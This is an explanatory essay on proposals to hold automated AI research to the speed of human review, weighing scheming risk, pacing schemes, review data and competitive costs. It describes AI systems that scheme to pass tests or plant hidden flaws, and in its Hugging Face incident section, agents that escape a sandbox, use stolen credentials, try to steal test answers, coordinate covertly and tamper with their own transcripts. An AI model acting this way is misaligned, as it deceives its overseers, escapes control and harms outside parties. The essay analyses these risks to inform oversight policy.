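# Competitive pressure against limiting AI progress to human review speed

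## Why some propose holding AI work to the speed of human review

A review limit is a rule that AI-driven research or decisions may advance only as fast as people can verify them. Some people propose one because AI systems write software, run experiments and suggest new designs faster than human experts can read the results.

Human verification here means that a person checks a piece of AI work well enough to accept or reject it without relying on the AI's own account of it. An engineer verifies a model's code if she reads it or runs tests that she wrote, but not if she approves it because the model's summary seems sensible.

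The debate centres on automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how the company moved in that direction. Its staff wrote their own code until 2023, then began pasting in snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 had coding agents that could edit entire files. By Anthropic's own count, cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's R&D work with people supervising only in broad terms, and by August that share had reached 26%.

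Better AI systems provide a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds even better systems. If this feedback loop is strong enough, it leads to an intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven research compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Chan and colleagues think software improvements alone could cause one, because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas new chips take years. They also list obstacles that might prevent it: ideas get harder to find, experiments use scarce computing power, some tasks are hard to automate, and training runs take months. They describe the evidence as preliminary and mixed in places.

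### From undetected scheming to a slower pace

A fast AI research workforce would be welcome if people could trust it. The argument for a review limit starts from the possibility of scheming, in which an AI system behaves well under observation in order to pursue goals its developers did not intend. More testing tends to expose more of an ordinary system's defects, but a scheming system passes because it is being tested. A good test record is therefore what one would expect from both an honest system and a scheming one.

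Developers can test whether an AI behaves well but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters", a safety researcher at Google DeepMind wrote in a comment that the blogger thezvi collected in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). Developers can also check the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects that method to become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* (2026). None of this is evidence that any current model schemes, but the case for holding AI work to the speed of human review assumes only that developers could not rule it out with the tests they have.

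A company that cannot tell whether its AI system has a hidden aim may not be able to rely on a second AI system to check, even though an AI reviewer could keep up with the work. The reviewer probably came out of similar training on similar data, so whatever gave the first system a hidden aim may have given the reviewer one too. The company would also have to trust the reviewer's verdict, which is itself AI output. Chan and colleagues call the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved challenge, and they warn that misaligned systems, whose goals depart from their developers' intentions, could "poison" the development of their successors.

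The claim that AI reviewers share the faults of the systems they review has the least support of any step in the argument. It is a reasonable suspicion, but Chan and colleagues don't give a rate at which it happens. A reviewer from another company, or an older and weaker model, might well not share the fault, though a weaker model may also fail to understand what it reads. The argument can still rest on a more modest claim, that a person should make the final check as long as nobody knows how often an AI reviewer would approve bad work.

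When AI systems produce work faster than people can verify it, the backlog of unchecked work grows every day. A company can set a review limit, which holds production to what people can verify, or it can relax the check and use some work that no one has verified. In a hypothetical company, a thousand reviewers who each verify ten changes a day can handle 10,000. If its AI systems produce 200,000 changes a day, the backlog grows by 190,000 a day, and if the company uses every change anyway, people will have verified only 5% of them.

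Tax authorities and factory inspectors work from samples, and a random 5% sample gives a good estimate of the rate of ordinary errors. Scheming is harder to catch this way because one planted change may do the damage, and a 5% sample would miss it 95% of the time. If there were ten such changes, the sample would still miss all of them about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). A company also couldn't easily hire enough reviewers to check everything. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands of people such companies now employ. Better tools would raise V if people could trust them without relying on the AI under review.

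A review limit suits a period when experts could understand AI work if they had the time, but nobody has a dependable test for scheming. If somebody invents such a test, the reason for putting a person at the end of every chain largely disappears. If AI work passes beyond what people can follow at any speed, waiting for human review no longer protects anyone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman raise this second possibility in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). In a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* (2026), they warn that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

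### Review limits, pacing and pauses

Most of the public argument in 2026 has been about pacing, a broader idea than limiting AI work to the speed of human review. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth in capabilities of frontier models, the most capable in existence, without halting it. A pause halts some training, research or deployment for a period. A review limit is one possible way to pace, in which the speed of human checking sets the speed of the work. The best-known proposals of 2026 are for pacing, and few of them tie the pace to human review.

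Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the most prominent advocate of pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asked that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm that they had, and he said he did not mean a halt to training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), arguing for pausing AI R&D as soon as possible and using the time to seek an international agreement.

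Other schemes slow AI work by measures that have little to do with how fast people can review it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies move computing power from research on new capabilities to uses such as serving customers and safety research, with an independent auditor checking their records. That would slow AI research whether or not anyone used the time to read its output. OpenAI's proposal is more closely tied to human oversight. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass successive capability thresholds, with the first threshold depending mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. But this condition applies to a model as a whole, so a model that met it could still produce far more each day than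 people could read.

Among the prominent proposals, Amodei's waiting period comes closest to limiting AI work to the speed of human review. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The interval would give human researchers time to study the new model's properties, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

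A waiting period still differs from a review limit because it ends on a set date, unless the agency steps in, even if the researchers are only halfway through. Under a review limit, work resumes when people have finished checking, which could be sooner or much later. Anthropic's trial also lets models the company has cleared for internal use continue security and safety research during the 14 days. This is sensible, but it means that AI may do part of the work of establishing whether AI is safe, and somebody has to check that part too.

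ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) does not count a delay before public release as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the company. Similarly, if people review models only before customers get them, the automated research behind those models can proceed unchecked.

### The Hugging Face incident and the call for pacing

A security breach in July 2026 illustrated these worries. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment it believed was sealed. The models found a previously unknown vulnerability, reached the open internet, and used stolen credentials to break into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked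 it to the tests. According to the early account, the models were trying to steal the answers to the test.

Later investigations added details. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents their tasks in isolation from one another, but the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The tampering is the most relevant part for human review, because a reviewer would read the transcript, and a transcript that the agent can alter is no more reliable than the agent's own account. The incident shows that a developer can be slow to learn what its own systems are doing. It does not establish scheming in the full sense, since agents can cheat on a test and cover their tracks without having any aim beyond the test.

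The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July, shortly after OpenAI's disclosure. Eventually, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed it. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text, but support was uneven across companies. In an early tally that thezvi reproduced, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's workforce, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. thezvi also remarked on the absence of Elon Musk's xAI.

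The signatories made a modest request for Washington to back joint work among countries on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they do not want a pause. They turned to government because, they wrote, each company and each country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories include senior staff at rival firms, who rarely make such statements about their own employers.

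Some critics thought the statement too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose comments thezvi also reproduced, objected to its talk of strengthening oversight and asked how oversight would solve the problem. The same question applies to a review limit. If a reviewer finds that a system cannot be trusted, somebody must still know how to repair it or be willing to leave it switched off.

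Amodei answers that researchers could now use the time to learn how to make the repair. In 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause, he saw little sense in slowing down and asked, "what would you do with the extra time?" That year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compared studying their alignment to doing human psychology on bacteria. Current models can do these things, so researchers can study the failures directly. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

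Two developments changed Amodei's mind about the urgency: the acceleration he had seen since roughly the summer of 2026, which he attributes mainly to AI's growing part in building AI, and the Hugging Face incident. He concedes that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. Both that forecast and his estimate of what a year or two of slowdown would achieve are his own extrapolations. Lifland doubts the estimate and thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. Amodei's point about 2023, that delay is more useful when there is something informative to examine, holds whichever of them is right.

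### The objection from less careful rivals

Amodei's case depends on the slowdown being coordinated, so his plan moves from inspectors inside companies to agreements between states. The main objection to a review limit is that, without coordination, it slows only the developers who keep to it. If two developers are close to building a very powerful system, and the one that checks everything accepts a limit while the one that checks almost nothing ignores it, the second is likely to finish first, with a system that nobody has verified. The limit would then have put the less careful developer ahead, which is worse than having no limit.

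The careful developer would lose influence as well as its position. Amodei has long argued that a company can lead its competitors to safer practices by example, but he grants that this works better for the company in the lead. The stakes are higher between countries. Nolan describes a long-held belief that a pause in AI development would give China an advantage, and Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The ChinaTalk essay disputes part of this, arguing that Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and would have less to learn from if those models came out more slowly.

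The objection does not weaken the earlier argument about scheming, because unverified work is no more trustworthy when a competitor is also producing it. The objection is that one party's restraint does not make the world safer. Many advocates of pacing agree, which is why they ask for shared rules. OpenAI faced this difficulty when it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work. According to NDTV Profit, it described the halt as a "real competitive cost", which it accepted without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards.

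## Forms of the limit and how much each slows the work

How much a careful developer gives up by keeping a limit depends on what the limit requires people to do. Under the strictest rule, a person approves every item of AI work. Under a looser one, people check a sample, or only the items where a mistake would do the most harm. Two other proposals apply to the whole research programme. One caps how much capabilities may grow in a given period, and the other moves resources out of capability research once a company crosses a threshold. Both are forms of pacing, and they work as review limits only if somebody sets the cap or threshold according to what people can check.

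### A person approves every item

Under full review, each piece of an AI system's output moves to the next stage only if a person accepts it. The company counts these approvals.

To see how much this slows the work, take a research project that would occupy people for one year on their own. A share of that year, h, stays at human speed because people must still do that part themselves. AI does the remaining share, 1 − h, and does it a times as fast, so that part takes (1 − h)/a of a year. The whole project then takes h + (1 − h)/a years, and the speed-up S is one divided by this time:

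S = 1/(h + (1 − h)/a)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose the AI is 100 times as fast as people. If 30% of the original work stays at human speed, a one-year project takes 0.307 years, a speed-up of about 3.3 times. If 10% stays at human speed, it takes 0.109 years, a speed-up of about 9 times. If none does, the speed-up is 100 times.

| AI's speed-up on its own part (a) | S when h = 0.3 | S when h = 0.1 | S when h = 0.01 |
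|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.7 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 1,000 times | 3.3 | 9.9 | 91 |

S cannot exceed 1/h, however fast the AI becomes. A company with h at 0.3 gains almost nothing from an AI ten times faster, but it nearly triples its pace if it gets h down to 0.1. It could lower h by giving reviewers better tools or by having them read less carefully.

The values of h here are illustrative, not measured. Some of h would remain even without a rule. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems still misrepresent their work or get stuck, so people have to step in. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

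This human share should shrink as AI improves. In the economic model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the share of research tasks that only people can do falls as the technology advances. Tasks in that model can also partly substitute for one another, so a developer short of human work can make up some of the shortage with more AI work. Amdahl's law allows for neither effect, so it understates how much an unrestricted developer could speed up. It fits full review better, because that rule requires people to do the checking whatever the AI can do, and more AI work cannot replace a missing approval.

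The formula describes a single project, but a company runs many at once, and they share the same reviewers. Suppose 100 items arrive each day and people can check 20. The backlog grows by 80 a day and reaches 2,400 after 30 days, when a new item must wait 120 days. A company that keeps the rule must eventually hold its AI to 20 items a day, however fast the AI is. The limit slows research most when each step depends on the last. If each experiment waits a day for approval, ten unrelated experiments can wait at the same time, but ten that each need the previous result take ten days, even if the AI needs only a minute for each.

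A company can get around a limit on the number of approvals by putting more changes in each item. If each item contains five changes, 20 approvals a day cover 100 changes. Reviewers can also approve an item without reading it, and that approval looks the same in the records as one that followed an hour's work.

### What happened to review at one software company

Software companies already have a version of this queue. The best evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target for engineers to double their output with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a company's code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main version.

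The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared the change in each developer's output after that person began using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Average monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09, but this includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. The researchers' main estimate of AI's effect is a factor of 1.46, which is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it. Two stricter statistical methods put the average gain from adoption at only about 14% to 18%, and neither result is firmly distinguishable from zero. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

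The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

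These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a review limit would have reduced the company's output. If volume grew 3.1 times while the commented share fell from 39% to 21%, people commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before. If the company had kept the commented share at 39%, with the same reviewers doing the same amount of work, its volume could have grown about 1.7 times instead of 3.1, which would have reduced its final output by close to half.

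It did not get faster at careful review either. Before the rise in volume, 90% of changes that received a commented review were finished within about 63 hours. That figure rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026. For all merged changes, the equivalent figure peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more of them skipped the slow review queue.

The study does not show that the unread code was bad. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature. But these measures can miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain, and they would miss a flaw that someone had planted to stay hidden. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with generous AI budgets and many new projects, and it made business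 software. The study is evidence of what managers and reviewers do when they have an output target and no rule requiring them to check everything.

A survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), links the large volume of AI-written changes to fatigue and to shallow or skipped review. Some people in the software industry see human review as the obstacle to AI's promised gains, while others want someone accountable at every step. StrongDM, a software company, tells its coding agents that humans must not review code.

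### Checking a sample or only high-stakes items

Sampling removes most of the delay from human review. Suppose h is 0.3 and consists entirely of checking. If people check one item in ten, the human part of the project falls to 0.03 of the original time, and with an AI 100 times as fast the speed-up rises from 3.3 to about 27.

A sampling rule ties the pace of the work to the number of reviewers only if it sets a fixed percentage of items to check. If a company must check 20% of its items and its reviewers can handle 20 a day, it can use at most 100 a day. Under a rule that requires only 20 checks a day, the AI could produce 10,000 items a day and the company would still comply after checking 0.2% of them.

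If an outsider picks the sample at random after the AI has submitted its work, the research team can't offer only its tidiest items, and the AI can't predict which items someone will read and behave well only on those. A random sample will still usually miss a single planted flaw.

An alternative is to reserve scarce human attention for the decisions that matter most. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough note that the research organisation Forethought shared for feedback, describes a scheme in which a responsible third party would approve a company's high-stakes decisions. These include whether to improve capabilities rapidly, how to use a large AI workforce and how to handle the risks of a new system. A company probably makes few such decisions in a month, so outside approval would hardly slow its daily work.

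It would also leave thousands of smaller changes unread, and a scheming system would have good reason to act there. Forethought itself worries about misaligned AI that subtly corrupts the development process so that later models share its aims. It relies on other defences against this, such as restricting what the AI can do and monitoring it inside the company, though if AI does the monitoring, somebody has to trust that AI.

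The weak point is the labeling, because a team in a hurry can call a change routine or split a sensitive change into parts that each look routine. If an AI system sorts the changes, people rely on it to identify which of its own work they need to read. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review and to keep track of the code that people no longer read, which makes the gap in review visible but doesn't close it.

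### Capping the growth of capabilities

A growth cap applies to results, so nobody has to approve each item. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider making continued development or deployment conditional on how far capabilities rise within a given period. To use such a cap as a review limit, a regulator would have to work out how much new capability people can examine in, say, three months, and permit no more than that.

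In Forethought's version, a developer would set its own limit by working out how fast it could improve its models and still be safe under its existing procedures, and would commit not to go faster. As progress speeds up, a developer must repeat its safety tests more often, staff have less time to discover what a new model can do, and a whistleblower may run out of time to speak up.

The note measures pace by software progress, which includes the rate at which better methods cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. If a developer used to halve this requirement every 12 months and AI made its progress three times as fast, it would halve the requirement every four months, an eightfold cut in a year. Forethought regards AI that could cause such a tripling as very dangerous and wants companies to act before they reach it. A company would check its progress every two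 months. Unless it had strong safeguards, it would pause if it had made three years' worth of progress at the 2020 to 2023 pace within 18 months and AI was plausibly the cause. To catch a sudden jump, it would also test whether a model could do AI research tasks alone, for instance five out of a set of ten.

How much a cap slows progress depends on how fast progress would be without it. If progress would otherwise run at ten times today's pace, a cap at twice today's pace makes it five times slower. If it would otherwise run at one and a half times today's pace, the same cap doesn't slow it at all.

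Measuring today's pace is harder than this arithmetic implies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects existing estimates of how quickly algorithms improve. Two of these cover the whole development process, and the computing power needed for a given capability falls 3.5-fold a year in one and tenfold in the other. On a logarithmic scale, which is the way to compare compound growth rates, the second is nearly twice as fast as the first. The choice of estimate could therefore almost trigger Forethought's alarm by itself, or hide a real doubling of the pace.

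Chan and colleagues want companies to report on research automation in a standard form to governments and outside auditors. Useful measures include the fraction of research contributions that AI produces, the pace of efficiency gains, and how research spending is divided among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this division of spending. They cite OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months, but without the starting share, this growth is weak evidence of how much of the research AI now does.

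A developer could stay under a cap by making little effort when it tests its own model. It could also save up improvements during one period and train on all of them at the start of the next. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. If only the narrow ones accelerated, a regulator who watched a general index might see ordinary growth and miss the rapid gains in the skill that drives automated AI R&D. Outsiders would also need access to the measurements, which is harder to arrange between rival states.

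Forethought allows a company to exceed its speed limit if keeping it would mean falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The company may also adopt a new policy with a higher limit. This addresses the objection about careless rivals, but it gives every company a reason to claim that its rivals are careless. Unless someone outside the company judges whether the claim is true, the limit will weaken as competition increases.

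### Moving resources once a threshold is crossed

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed a more conditional scheme in August 2026. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI R&D are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company passed that level, policymakers would encourage it to move computing power and staff from those activities to either spreading existing AI more widely or doing research that makes further automation safer, including research on society's defences. IFP would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, write guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities.

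IFP expects that capabilities might still improve much faster under this scheme than they do today, and does not intend it to bring research down to human speed. It mainly wants to prevent daily jumps as large as the one in hacking skill that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. It leaves open what the thresholds should be and whether they should depend on the speed of the work or the kind of capability, so nobody can yet calculate how much the scheme would slow anyone down.

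Suppose a company crossed a threshold and moved half of its research chips to other uses. Its pace might fall by about half if progress depends on how many experiments it can run. The drop would be smaller if clever researchers, human or AI, can make do with fewer experiments.

Companies could game this scheme by relabelling capabilities work as safety research. Some work is both. For example, making a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research and also improves the product. Forethought suggested that companies use more than twice as much computing power on AI labour for alignment as on AI labour for capabilities, but it called the number somewhat arbitrary and conceded that the two kinds of work might be hard to separate.

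Even an honest reallocation may not slow a company for long. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, better AI brings in revenue, revenue buys more chips, and more chips produce better AI. A company that moves chips from research to serving customers could therefore progress more slowly this year but faster in two years. To have a lasting effect, policymakers would have to limit what the company did with the extra revenue, or direct more of the resources to safety research.

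### How fast the work might go without a limit

How much any of these rules slows the work depends on how fast it would go without them. Once AI does all of the research, better software provides more or better AI researchers, who improve the software further, but new ideas also become harder to find. Economists who study this compare the two effects using a quantity called the returns to research effort, or r. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the feedback loop and progress slows over time. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates.

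Chan and colleagues give a simple version of the mathematics. Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the effective amount of research labour. The rate of improvement is

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

where λ describes how much extra labour helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Under full automation the researchers are themselves software, so Chan and colleagues assume that E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β). It increases as software improves if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r, defined as λ/β, is above 1.

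Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data in three subfields of AI research, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. The averages of their figures give a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

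This result rests on the strong assumptions that AI has already taken over all AI R&D, that r stays constant, and that nothing else limits progress. The estimates of r are also imprecise. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour crudely, by counting the people who published papers. Their data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, and some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on more chips, which would make the true r lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make r higher.

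Present systems do not appear to have reached the point where progress accelerates by itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point above Opus 4.7. They compare the 16-point rise since Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. If all of that gain came over those 16 points, it works out at about 9% per point. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably lower still, although it seems to be rising.

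IFP adds that independent tests by Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, showed no recent acceleration in capabilities as of August 2026. In a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, AI does more than 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032. The tenfold pace may therefore result from a stage that companies have not reached, so it is not an estimate of how much a review limit would slow them today.

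In the same model, however, a limit would slow the work more later. Under full review, the number of human reviewers restricts how much AI labour a company can use. If this holds E constant, the growth rate is proportional to A^(−β), which falls as software improves because ideas keep getting harder to find. A company with the limit would slow down while a company without it accelerated. The model overstates this gap, since better tools could let people verify more each year and the model leaves out growth in computing power. But the gap would still clearly grow, and it would be widest if r turned out to be high, which is also when people would most want time to check.

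### Whether other bottlenecks already set the pace

One reply is that a review limit would slow AI research only a little, because the research already has to wait for experiments and for training runs, which can take three months or more. If experiments produce only 15 results a day and people can check 20, review does not slow the company down.

The formula can include time spent waiting for experiments. Suppose this wait, which AI cannot shorten, takes up 30% of the original project time, and AI does everything else 100 times as fast. The speed-up without any human review is about 3.3. If review keeps another 10% of the original time at human speed, the speed-up falls to about 2.5, so review reduces the company's pace by about a quarter. Without the wait for experiments, the same amount of review would have cut the speed-up from 100 to about 9. Review could slow the work even less if people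 read the last result while the next experiment was running.

The reply therefore succeeds if experiments are a bottleneck. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tests this by estimating how easily AI developers can replace computing power with research labour. If the two are good substitutes, a company with millions of AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by having them think harder about each experiment. If the two are complements, the extra researchers mostly wait for chips.

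Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the baseline version, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, and a software-driven acceleration could proceed. In the second version, which allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are strong complements, and extra labour achieves little without more chips. Better algorithms would not necessarily help in that case. Chan and colleagues explain that better algorithms reduce the computing power an experiment needs but make frontier training more efficient in the same proportion, so a company that trains larger models needs larger experiments too.

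Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. They already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, which favours the baseline version. But some methods help only at large scale, and a small test would miss these. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Experiments therefore use a lot of computing, but a company might run many of them simply because they are useful. The estimate also doesn't show what the company would do if it had far more researchers and no more chips.

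The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a different argument in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra. He thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can develop, because systems such as travel-booking agents must learn from failures in real organisations, where mistakes are costly and people may not want to be test subjects. This is plausible for many products but applies less well to automated AI R&D, where an agent can change code, run it and see the result without leaving the company's computers.

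Cotra worries that companies will build very capable general systems almost entirely through internal use and simulated environments, and only then release them. Narayanan agreed that it would count against his view if AI systems succeeded in carrying skills over from games to open-ended tasks. He also said he would change his mind substantially if companies were rapidly giving AI systems broad authority over company affairs, including purchasing and large sums of money. The rising share of R&D that Anthropic's AI completes with only high-level supervision points in that direction, but it concerns research and falls well short of the test Cotra and Narayanan discussed.

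Progress might also slow because AI helps with only some parts of the research. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to verify, such as making a model run more efficiently, and smaller ones in areas such as the basic design of models. If a training process needs both kinds of improvement, the slower one will soon limit overall progress. A review limit would slow the easily verified work less, because a person can check it with a test she wrote herself. It would slow research on model design more, but AI may not speed up that research as much anyway.

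Any of these bottlenecks could keep a review limit from slowing the work much for a while, but the bottleneck might not last as long as the limit. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, by an estimate in Cunningham and colleagues' survey, and human reading speed does not keep up. Two years at that rate could cut the wait for experiments in the example to about a tenth, provided that the experiments did not get bigger. The speed-up would then be about 27-fold without review and about 7-fold with it, so review would reduce the company's pace by more than two-thirds. If experiments had to grow in step with the chips, the wait would not change, and review would still reduce the pace by about a quarter.

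## What happens when one company or country slows down alone

In the examples above, human review cut a company's pace by a quarter to more than two-thirds. If the company's rivals had no such limit, it would lose ground to them every month. This would hurt its sales, funding and hiring, and also its research, because developers now use each model to help build the next.

### What waiting costs a developer

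A company that holds back a new model must keep selling its old one against newer competitors, which customers compare on price as well as ability. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that it matched Claude Fable 5 on coding-agent tasks at less than half the cost per task (quoted in Willison, 2026). An Anthropic customer with large coding bills had a reason to switch from the day of the release. If OpenAI had delayed it, that customer would have kept paying Anthropic in the meantime.

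Investors have paid for future growth, so they have reason to dislike delay. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that in mid-November OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation and Anthropic was days from its stock market debut. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimated that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on the story of AI's growth, which gives many people outside the industry a stake in its speed.

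Rodriguez (2026), on the 80,000 Hours podcast, adds that rivals can use the time to attract the best researchers. This is plausible, since many researchers want to work on the strongest models, but speed can also drive people away. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a reckless race with OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. One resignation is weak evidence, but together with the 1,386 signatures on the July statement, it suggests that a company known for restraint might keep some people whom a faster one would lose.

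A company that slows down alone also gives up some of the AI help its researchers use, and this loss grows as agents do more of the work. OpenAI calculated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. This did not make OpenAI's research four times as fast. Agents did very little of the high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Still, researchers who lose access to the best model have to go back to a weaker one, which delays the next model.

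Rodriguez explains why a company that pauses alone would fall further behind as AI takes over more of the research. If OpenAI stops for a month today, its competitors get about a month ahead. If a competitor's AI could do all the work of AI research, thousands of copies could do several months' worth of research in that month, improving along the way.

How slowing down alone hurts a company depends on what it holds back. If it delays a public release while its own staff keep using the model, it loses sales but its research continues. If it instead limited automated AI R&D to the speed of human review, it could keep selling its existing models, but its research would slow at once and its products would fall behind later.

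### How long a lead lasts

A company with a large enough lead can afford to slow down for a while. Let G be its lead, in months of progress at today's pace, and let v_leader and v_rival be the two companies' speeds as multiples of today's pace. After t months the leader has advanced by v_leader × t and the rival by v_rival × t, so the remaining lead is G − (v_rival − v_leader) × t. The rival draws level when this reaches zero:

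t = G/(v_rival − v_leader)

If a company with a 4-month lead slows to half speed, a rival working at today's pace catches up in 8 months, since 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8. If the rival doubles its pace, it catches up in 4/(2 − 0.5), or about 2.7 months. If the slowed company is still at least as fast as the rival, the rival never catches up.

| Lead at the start | Leader at half speed, rival at today's pace | Leader stopped, rival at today's pace | Leader at half speed, rival at double pace |
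|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | 1 month | 0.7 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 4 months | 2.7 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 12 months | 8 months |

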